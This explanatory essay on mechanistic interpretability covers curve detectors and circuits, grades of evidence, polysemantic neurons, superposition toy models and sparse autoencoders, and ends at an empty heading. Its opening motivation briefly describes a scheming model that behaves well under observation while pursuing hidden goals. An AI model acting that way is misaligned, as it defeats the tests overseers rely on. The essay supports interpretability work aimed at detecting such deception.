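# Why some interpretability puzzles stay unsolved for years, and what that implies for timelines

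## What interpretability studies, and what would count as solving one of its puzzles

Interpretability studies how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Developers design the training procedure but not the computation that results. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody decides what any particular number is for. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, tries to recover the resulting computation piece by piece. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

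Researchers settled some interpretability puzzles within two years, but others have stayed open for much longer. This matters because some plans for making AI safe rely on people reading a model's internals before models become too powerful to check by watching what they do. Watching fails if a model is scheming, i.e. behaving well under observation while pursuing some other goal, because a scheming model and an honest one can give the same answers to every test. In *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao gives this as a main reason for wanting mechanistic understanding. Elhage and colleagues hoped to go further and anticipate the safety problems of powerful models not yet built. Interpretability researchers do not set the deadline for either use, so it matters how long they take to get from noticing a puzzle to having an explanation others can rely on.

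### Neurons, layers and directions

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes in numbers from several other units and puts out one number. It multiplies each input by a weight set during training and adds up the results. An invented car-detecting neuron might have three inputs, for wheels, windows and fur, with weights 2, 1 and −3. A photograph of a car produces the inputs 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The weighted sum is (2 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.5) − (3 × 0.1) = 1.8, and the neuron outputs 1.8. A photograph of a cat on a windowsill produces 0, 0.6 and 0.9. The sum is 0.6 − 2.7 = −2.1, but the neuron outputs 0 because a final step called ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns every negative sum into zero. Real neurons usually also add a constant before that step.

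Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of earlier layers as its inputs. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on a given input, and researchers use the same word for the whole list of these numbers across a layer. A layer of 500 neurons gives a list of 500 numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space of 500 dimensions. A direction in that space assigns a weight to each neuron, and its value is the weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. If two neurons output 2 and 1, a direction that gives them weights of 0.5 and 1 has a value of 2. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of zero on every other neuron.

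Directions matter because networks may use them to represent features, which are properties of the input such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. The field has no stricter agreed definition of a feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as any function that assigns one number to each input, and then claims that the features inside networks are directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any subspace of a layer's representation, possibly one with several dimensions, and leaves it to experiment whether the subspace means anything. Allowing several dimensions is useful because researchers have found that networks represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circular loops, which do not fit on a single line, according to Goodfire's *the world inside neural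 networks*.

### InceptionV1 and the three claims of "Zoom In"

The early work had one main test subject, an image classifier called InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, describe the network, which they entered in that year's ImageNet competition under the name GoogLeNet. It sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, some of them as close as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog. It has 22 layers with weights, and most of these belong to modules in which several branches run side by side. One branch covers single positions in the image, others cover patches of 3×3 or 5×5 positions, another pools neighbouring values, and the module joins all their outputs into one list. (The branches later became a puzzle of their own.)

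InceptionV1 has around 10,000 unique neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that published much of the early work. The network applies the same weights at every position in the image, and the count leaves out the resulting copies. That is few enough neurons for a group of people to go through one at a time. A team at OpenAI took up the task and described it in a series of short articles called Circuits, which opened with the essay *Zoom In* on 10 March 2020.

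In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called deliberately speculative. They modeled these on the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still in textbooks, and the third was badly wrong.

The first claim Olah and colleagues at OpenAI made was that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. Many researchers doubted this, some because they thought that networks rely mostly on texture, or that neurons which look meaningful are flukes of interpretation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a related worry from studies going back to 2018, that how selectively a unit responds is a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. The OpenAI team's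 best counterexample was a family of curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation. The team gave seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves. Images generated to excite such a neuron as much as possible show curves. Photographs that excite it strongly contain curves, and so do the artificial drawings that excite it. As a photograph is rotated, one detector gradually stops firing and the next in the family starts. The other three arguments concern the weights: how earlier line and curve neurons feed the detector, how later circle and spiral neurons use it, and whether a version with hand-set weights behaves the same way.

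Those last arguments depend on the claim about circuits. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, and Olah and colleagues held that people can understand circuits too. A 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one at the same orientation, and the positive weights themselves form a curve. When the two orientations are opposed, the weights are negative. A larger circuit, spanning four layers, detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, each inhibiting the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. To read weights like this, one must know what the neurons at both ends respond to, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

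The remaining claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. The evidence was thin, and Olah and colleagues called it "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of simple features recur in several image networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV3, and in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. If universality holds, work on one network carries over to the next, and researchers could eventually draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features. Otherwise, researchers have to start again with every important model and, as Olah and colleagues put it, "hope they stop changing every year".

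### From image models to language models

By the end of 2021, language models were coming into wide use, but nobody had tried to analyze them the way the Circuits team had tried to analyze InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic began by studying the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors. Its structure differs enough from InceptionV1's that they had to rework much of that team's approach.

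A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result. If the stream holds (1, 0, 2) and a layer adds (0, 3, −1), the next layer reads (1, 3, 1). Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain neurons much like the car detector above.

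The stream has no neurons. Layers read from it and write to it only by weighted sums, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate the layers' weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything, and little reason to examine coordinates one by one, although that approach had worked tolerably well for neurons in InceptionV1. The stream is also crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

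Elhage and colleagues began with the smallest models they found useful, which had at most two layers, compared with GPT-3's 96, and no MLP layers. They acknowledged that they had made much less progress on MLP neurons than on attention, and called this a major weakness of the work.

### Four grades of "solved"

When researchers explain a neuron, a circuit or a general pattern, their evidence can be strong or weak. Joshi and colleagues complain that papers often describe evidence of one strength in language that fits another. The evidence can be sorted into four grades, from weakest to strongest: the explanation fits known examples, it predicts new ones, it holds up when researchers intervene on the model, and it accounts for nearly all of the model's behaviour.

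Finding an explanation that fits the known examples is easy. Someone looks at the photographs that excite a neuron, sees a curve in each and writes down "curve detector". But several explanations usually fit. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine Spanish article. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "fires for doctors" and "fires for men" fit equally well. Only the first would mean that the model guesses a person's gender from their profession.

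An explanation that predicts new examples has overcome this problem. The two accounts of the translation model, for instance, predict different results for a sentence about a man who is a plumber. The work on curves included tests of this sort. For *Curve Detectors*, another article in the Circuits series, Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated pictures, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. His labels separated cleanly by activation. He and his co-authors also drew curves of every orientation and curvature, which raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

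All of this is still correlation. Joshi and colleagues borrow a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with association at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this very case) at the top. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. If the activations in some layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, then refusal is readable from that layer, but it doesn't follow that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might be driving both the activations and the refusal.

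An explanation must therefore survive intervention, meaning that changing the part should change the behaviour in the way the explanation predicts. Olah and colleagues adopted this standard, writing that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went further and built curve neurons from scratch, setting the weights by hand based on what they had learned. The artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Few explanations in the field have evidence this strong. For a puzzle about a general pattern, where there is no single part to edit, the equivalent test is to change the supposed cause during training and see whether the pattern goes away.

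Interventions can mislead too. Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a part matters, showing what it does, and showing how the parts work together. They give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing at once if experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region but recover their song if the region is permanently destroyed, because the sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) from a language model, later components partly compensate, so the measured effect mixes the head's own contribution with the rest of the network's reaction. As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose stating beforehand which quantities should change, when, and which should stay the same.

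The highest grade is coverage, which means that the explanation accounts for nearly all of what the model does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines this in a way that can be tested for a single behaviour. Researchers choose a measure of the behaviour, keep the parts of the network included in the explanation, and replace everything else with values drawn from some baseline. If the measure stays about the same, the explanation is approximately complete for that behaviour and that baseline. This qualification is serious because an explanation can pass on ordinary inputs but leave out a part that matters only on rare ones, where the safety worries tend to be.

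Even curve detectors, the best-studied family of neurons in the best-studied network, fall short here. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's average output in Cammarata's labelled sample. He and his co-authors attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible, since closer analysis revealed faint curves in many of the images he had passed over. They also noticed gaps in the orientations that the family covers. Four years after *Zoom In*, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported more curve detectors, which fill earlier gaps and which nobody could see by examining neurons one at a time.

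The situation is worse for whole models. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), research has so far covered only toy models or small fragments of larger ones, and the field lacks accepted metrics for completeness. Gao admits that "full understanding" has no watertight definition. He adds that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics he and others can devise, which he takes as a reason to work up through weaker ones. A commenter under his post thinks full understanding is out of reach, because a model contains an enormous amount of detail about the world, and being certain of any one answer about the model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. If the commenter is right, researchers can only approach full understanding, and the useful question about any explanation is how much it still leaves out.

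### Dating a puzzle

Four entries are enough to follow a puzzle through time: when someone first stated it, when the leading explanation appeared, when researchers tested that explanation on real networks rather than toy models built for the purpose, and which of the grades above the puzzle has in December 2026.

These dates are imprecise because publication lags behind the work and the starting date is partly a matter of choice. Olah began tracing neurons through their weights in 2018 and presented the ideas of *Zoom In* in a talk in 2019, a year before the essay came out. Figures in a 2013 paper by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus already hinted at curve detectors. The hand-built circuit of January 2021 came more than seven years after those figures, but ten months after *Zoom In*. It is better to count from the first clear statement of a puzzle, because a hint in a figure does not yet give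 anyone a problem to work on. However, this choice makes the field look faster than counting from the first hint would.

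## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, and the superposition explanation

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. The standard example is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron and got cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each recognisable as itself. This ruled out the possibility that the neuron detects some subtle visual property shared by cats and cars.

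Neurons that respond to unrelated things make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately.

People noticed the pattern some years before anyone proposed an explanation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons, which includes an example in its supplementary material. A 2017 article by Olah and others showed a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and suggested that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network. In March 2020, *Zoom In* raised the question of why such neurons form and proposed an answer.

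### The car circuit

The answer came from a circuit in the middle of InceptionV1. Layer 4c contains a car detector that responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. Its outgoing weights are spread over several neurons in the next layer that mostly seem to detect dogs, although one would expect that layer to have a car detector too.

Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had a clean car neuron and then mixed it with other things. If the network had never separated cars from dogs, polysemantic neurons might just be a sign that the separation is hard. Olah and colleagues called the phenomenon superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, a later layer can distinguish them by the whole pattern of activations, so the car feature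 needs no neuron of its own. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, which leaves plenty of room for features to share neurons.

This was a lot to rest on one circuit, which Olah and Nick Cammarata had found in 2019. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that it was the only example they showed and the only one he ever saw. He knows of no other published example, and by then he had come to think that they had misread both the circuit and the cat-and-car neuron.

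### A network with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so nobody can check directly whether they outnumber its neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by training small networks on made-up features.

The network's task is to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and recover it on the other side. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n. The transpose of the same matrix, Wᵀ, expands these back to n numbers. The network then adds a constant from the list b to each one and applies ReLU:

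output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap between the directions for features i and j. It determines how much feature j leaks into the output for feature i, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Training minimises the squared error between output and input, weighted by each feature's importance.

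Suppose two features share a single dimension, with weights of 1 and −1. If only the first is active, at 0.8, the compressed value is 0.8 and the expanded values are 0.8 and −0.8. ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, so the output is exactly right. If only the second is active, at 0.5, the compressed value is −0.5, and the output is right again. But if both are active at those strengths, the compressed value is 0.3, and the outputs are 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5.

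Without the ReLU, each feature would also cause an error whenever it was active alone, and sharing would never be worthwhile. A purely linear network keeps only the m most important features, however sparse the features are.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error from sharing one dimension between two features that are each either fully on or fully off. Let p be the probability that each feature is on, independently of the other. If the network drops one feature, it makes an error of 1 whenever that feature is on, so the average error is p. If the features share the dimension, both outputs are wrong by 1 whenever both features are on, so the average total error is 2p². When p is 0.1, the average error is 0.1 for dropping a feature and 0.02 for sharing. When p is 0.01, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002.

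Sharing therefore gives a lower loss whenever p is below one half. This slightly overstates the advantage of sharing, because a network that drops a feature can still use the constant b to output the feature's average. That lowers the loss from dropping to p(1 − p) and the break-even point to one third.

### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues mapped when sharing occurs in this two-feature network. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and they varied how often the features were active from always to one time in a hundred. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. Then they plotted whether the second feature was left out, had the dimension to itself, or shared it with the first.

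The resulting map has sharp borders, and the case of on-off features shows roughly where they fall. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing reduces the loss only when p is below about 8%. Above that, the added errors on the first feature outweigh the benefit of representing the second. The threshold is the same if the second feature is ten times as important, but the alternative to sharing is then to drop the first. The borders are sharp because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement changes abruptly where two curves cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, in the loose sense of a sudden jump.

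The paper's theoretical version of the map compared only three hand-picked arrangements. In a comment published alongside the paper, Tom McGrath solved the version without constants exactly and found another region. When both features are important and often active, they can end up with the same weight, about 0.71, so that each output is the average of the two features.

### Five features in two dimensions

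Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions, at several levels of sparsity. When the features were always active, the two most important ones got perpendicular directions and the other three were not represented. At 80% sparsity, four features formed two pairs of opposite directions and the fifth was not represented. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon.

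The pentagon represents five features as directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the others. If one feature is fully on, the five values before ReLU are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. ReLU sets the negative values to zero but leaves a false signal of 0.309 on each neighbour. Adding a constant of −0.309 before ReLU removes the false signals too, but it reduces the true one to 0.691.

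Longer directions can make up for the loss. With a squared length of 1.447, the active feature has a value of 1.447 and its neighbours have 0.447, so adding a constant of −0.447 leaves exactly 1 for the active feature and 0 for the rest. Training adjusted the networks in a similar way, so their pentagons do not lie on the unit circle.

Two dimensions can therefore carry five features without error, as long as only one is on at a time and it is fully on. A feature at half strength would read 0.276, because the constant subtracts the same amount from weak and strong signals. When two neighbours are on together, each adds 0.447 to the other, which cancels the constant, and both read 1.447 instead of 1. The result is worse when the two features are not neighbours, because each subtracts 1.171 from the other and both outputs fall to zero. The feature between them, which is off, reads 0.447.

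The table below gives the average squared error for each of the three arrangements, summed over the five features. These errors are for features that are equally important, either fully on or fully off, and independent of each other. For any dropped feature, the network outputs that feature's average value.

| Chance that each feature is on | Two features kept, three dropped | Two opposite pairs, one dropped | Pentagon |
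|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Sharing increases the error when the features are on half the time. At 20% the opposite pairs have the lowest error, and at 10% the pentagon does. The sharing arrangements produce errors only when at least two features are on, and the chance of that falls roughly with the square of p, while the error from dropping a feature falls only in proportion to p. By 1%, the pentagon has less than a twentieth of the error of dropping three features. The trained networks changed arrangement in the same order, but their features varied in strength and importance, so the exact values of p at which they switched may differ from these.

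### Larger shapes

Elhage and colleagues found more shapes when they put 400 equally important features into 30 dimensions. To describe the shapes, they calculated the fraction of a dimension each feature gets. If all the feature directions have length 1, this fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5, so each feature gets two fifths of a dimension. In an opposite pair, each feature gets half a dimension.

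In the trained networks, the fractions clustered at a few values: three quarters (features arranged as a tetrahedron), two thirds (a triangle), one half, two fifths and three eighths (a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted). The small shapes sat in mutually perpendicular parts of the space, so features in different shapes did not interfere with each other. Several of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electric charges spread out on a sphere.

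*Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that the polyhedra may be partly a quirk of its model, and later work supports this. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a related toy model in which each feature again gets no dimension, a whole dimension or part of one, depending on its importance and sparsity. But according to Shi and colleagues, that model favours one large group of overlapping features, whereas the original forms small shapes. The three possible outcomes for a feature therefore seem more general than the polyhedra.

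Correlations between features also affect how a network arranges them. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that tend to occur together got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring ones if there wasn't. Features that rarely occur together tended to point in opposite directions. Such correlations are common among real features, and the paper offers no comprehensive theory of how they affect the geometry.

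### From directions to neurons

So far the toy model has no polysemantic neurons, because its narrow layer has no neurons in the relevant sense. Its individual coordinates, like those of a transformer's residual stream, have no special meaning. Adding a ReLU to the narrow layer makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.

When Elhage and colleagues made this change, using ten features and five neurons, some neurons came to represent exactly one feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons represented several. The researchers were dissatisfied with this model because the added ReLU did nothing useful. If they allowed a constant in the narrow layer, training made it large enough that the ReLU never had any effect.

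Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a network to use its ReLU neurons to compute the absolute value of each feature. If features don't share neurons, this takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features. They trained 40 neurons on 100 features. Each neuron handled a single feature when the features were often active, but several when the features were sparse. In the sparse case, the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

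Many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would see one meaning and miss the others, which would appear only among the weaker activations. Researchers had already noticed this pattern in language models, and Elhage and colleagues took the resemblance as a hint that their toy model was on the right track.

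### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that some neurons respond to unrelated things. Under this explanation, features are directions, and a layer has more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues use a definition that doesn't mention neurons, in which a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition in at least three ways.

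The features may be perpendicular to each other but not lined up with the neurons. Suppose a layer represents just two features, cats and cars, in two coordinates. A cat adds 0.71 to both coordinates, while a car adds 0.71 to one and subtracts 0.71 from the other. Each coordinate responds to both cats and cars, but the two directions are perpendicular, so rotating by 45 degrees recovers the features perfectly. The ReLU in a real layer pushes features towards single neurons, but this push may be weak. If two features rarely occur together, mixing them rarely causes a mistake, and noise in training could outweigh the benefit of separating them.

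A neuron can also respond to more than one variable because the computation combines them. For example, a network can multiply x by y by computing (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, which requires neurons that respond to the sum and to the difference. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find that these neurons respond to both, even though the problem has only two dimensions.

Another possibility is that the network represents features in some form other than directions. For example, a neuron could output about 1 for cats and about 3 for cars, and later layers could distinguish the two levels. The neuron would be polysemantic, but the network would have no separate cat and car directions that could overlap.

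Finally, the network may have no features in any useful sense. Ten neurons that are each on or off can label 1,024 memorised items, as ten binary digits can. Each neuron would then fire for about half the items, and these would have nothing in common. Theoretical constructions of this kind often need implausibly precise weights, so training probably doesn't produce them exactly. Something similar might still occur in a network that has to memorise a lot of random data.

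Some neurons may only look polysemantic. A person who had never studied thermodynamics might find a neuron that responds both when a gas gets warmer and when two gases mix, and see two unrelated meanings where a physicist would see entropy. Words with several senses can cause a similar mistake. If a neuron fires for both the bank of a river and a bank that lends money, it may just be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that this confounds common measures of superposition, and that earlier studies did not check whether the inputs that activated a neuron shared a word form.

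### Polysemanticity by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) proposes that polysemantic neurons can also form by chance, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. A network starts training with random weights, so some neuron will happen to correlate slightly more than the rest with, say, dogs. Training amplifies this advantage. If there is also some pressure to keep most activations at zero, that neuron ends up as the only one representing dogs. But the same neuron may also have started out most correlated with airplanes, and then it can end up representing both.

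With n features and m neurons, a given pair of features has a 1/m chance of starting out with the same leading neuron. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is about n²/(2m). In the toy model in *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier write-up of the same work, about half of these collisions persist through training. If the two features have weights of opposite sign, the output ReLU separates them and training leaves both in place. If the signs match, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. For 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, the formula predicts about 50 collisions and 25 polysemantic neurons, even though nine tenths of the neurons are surplus. The counts in the experiments followed this formula.

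The two causes need different remedies. If polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons, adding neurons until they match the features would remove it. If it arises by accident, it becomes rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, which isn't feasible for a large model. But it might be possible to undo an accident without enlarging the network much. The write-up suggests copying the polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and training briefly, in the hope that each copy ends up representing one of the features.

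In this toy model, no two features are ever active at once. A commenter on the write-up predicted that accidental polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The authors agreed that this was worth testing, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together in practice.

### What the toy model left untested

Elhage and colleagues proved that superposition can occur. They knew the features in their networks, so they could count them and see that they outnumbered the dimensions. They also showed that superposition helps when features are sparse enough that sharing dimensions hurts performance less than dropping features would. The toy model doesn't show that superposition produced the cat-and-car neuron, or polysemantic neurons in language models. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that it was "very unclear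 what to generalize to real networks". They argued that their model's predictions were consistent with observations of real networks, but several of the alternatives above would be too.

Four years later, in September 2026, Shi and colleagues reported that nobody had still measured how much superposition, rotated features and accidents of training each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model. They also cite a 2021 result that complicates any such measurement. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the text that most strongly activated random directions in a language model, and found coherent patterns about as often as for actual neurons. Whether a neuron's top examples share one meaning or have several is therefore weak evidence about how the network stores information.

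The best evidence from real models concerns directions rather than neurons. A model by Liu and colleagues (2025) predicts that, under strong superposition, a network's loss should fall in inverse proportion to its width, since wider layers leave more room between directions. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison with open-weight language models, in which loss fell in inverse proportion to width raised to the power of about 0.91, close to the predicted 1. This is encouraging for superposition, but the comparison counts each token as a feature and covers only the final step, where the model turns its residual stream into predictions, not the MLP layers, where the polysemantic neurons are.

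Even in toy models, researchers have found it harder to show that networks compute in superposition than that they store features in it. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features and got a lower error than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the rest. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the set-up, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean task. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the others. Neurons came to share features only when they penalised large errors more heavily. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Whether training finds such a solution seems to depend on details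 that the original toy model did not vary.

An intervention during training would be a stronger test, and it is easy in the toy model. Penalizing the activations of the narrow layer eliminates superposition but raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected that something similar could work in real networks but would greatly reduce performance, because the features of language are so sparse. They also described leaving the trained network as it is and searching its activations for the overlapping directions, which is what researchers attempt with sparse autoencoders.

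## Sparse autoencoders as the proposed cure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to understand. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If features are overlapping directions that are rarely active, the dictionary entries might be those features.

### Encoder, dictionary and penalty

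Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and the dictionary has 4,096 entries, called latents. The encoder turns the list of 512 activations, x, into a list of 4,096 latent values, z. Each latent works like an ordinary ReLU neuron that has the 512 activations as its inputs. The decoder holds one direction of length 1 for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a reconstruction x̂ of the original activations:

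z = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

Training adjusts E, D, a and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the training loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent values, multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. Without this penalty, a dictionary wider than the layer could copy the activations without separating them into features.

The sparsity penalty favours descriptions that use few latents. Suppose two neurons output 1.2 and 1.6, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two latents can reproduce the activations exactly with values of 1.2 and 1.6, at a penalty of 2.8λ. The third can do so alone with a value of 2, at a penalty of 2λ. Training therefore favours the third, and researchers don't have to specify beforehand what it represents.

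Recovering 4,096 values from 512 numbers is impossible without restricting which combinations of values are allowed, and finding the sparsest combination exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that they preferred a simple encoder partly because a more powerful method might extract features that the model itself cannot access.

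### Why the values come out too small

The penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active. For a single latent with true value t and learned value z, training minimises (t − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = t − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, a true value of 3 becomes 2.8, 0.5 becomes 0.3, and anything below 0.2 becomes 0, so weak features lose the largest share of their value.

Later designs no longer penalize latents for the size of their activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several. Gated SAEs determine whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. TopK keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below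 it to zero. With a threshold of 1, for example, a value of 0.9 becomes 0 but a value of 3 stays 3. JumpReLU's penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their values.

Researchers still have to choose how sparse the dictionary should be, and nobody knows the right setting for a language model. In a synthetic experiment cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of 128 known features with k at 20 but only 23.4% with k at 50.

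### Towards Monosemanticity

Before settling on SAEs, the Anthropic team tried training models without superposition, the other approach Elhage and colleagues had proposed. Even when they allowed only one neuron to fire at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model therefore predicts better when the neuron mixes features, even without superposition.

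The team then trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They collected activations from 8 billion tokens and trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of their analysis concerns the dictionary with 4,096 latents.

One latent in this dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the researchers held the latent at its maximum value, the model began to write Arabic script after a list of numbers. No neuron had this role, and the team found only one Arabic example across the top 20 examples for every neuron. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose activations correlated with the first one's at 0.91.

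The team had picked these examples because they were easy to check. To assess the rest, co-author Adam Jermyn scored 412 samples from 162 neurons and latents without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. Bricken and colleagues considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning he typically could not even guess what a neuron represented.

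The only rater was also an author, which weakens the evidence, but the gap is very large. An automated test also favored the latents. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read a description of each latent or neuron and guessed which words it would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. The best-studied latents passed intervention tests as well. But the dictionary as a whole did not capture everything in the layer, because its reconstructions had errors.

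### "Primarily an engineering problem"

Chris Olah, who had led the work on *Zoom In* and co-authored the new paper, said he was now very optimistic about superposition and called it "primarily an engineering problem — hard, but less fundamental risk", according to AISafety.info. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, was more sceptical that SAEs would be a useful solution to polysemanticity.

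This was three and a half years after *Zoom In* and 13 months after the toy models. If Olah was right, solving the puzzle required only larger dictionaries, more computing power and better training methods, with no further ideas.

SAEs did scale to large models. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents. When they amplified a latent that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in almost any conversation. Leo Gao and others at OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4. After this, many people in the field treated SAEs and interpretability as nearly the same thing. But the bridge demonstration included no comparison with simpler methods, such as asking the model to talk about the bridge.

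### Splitting and absorption

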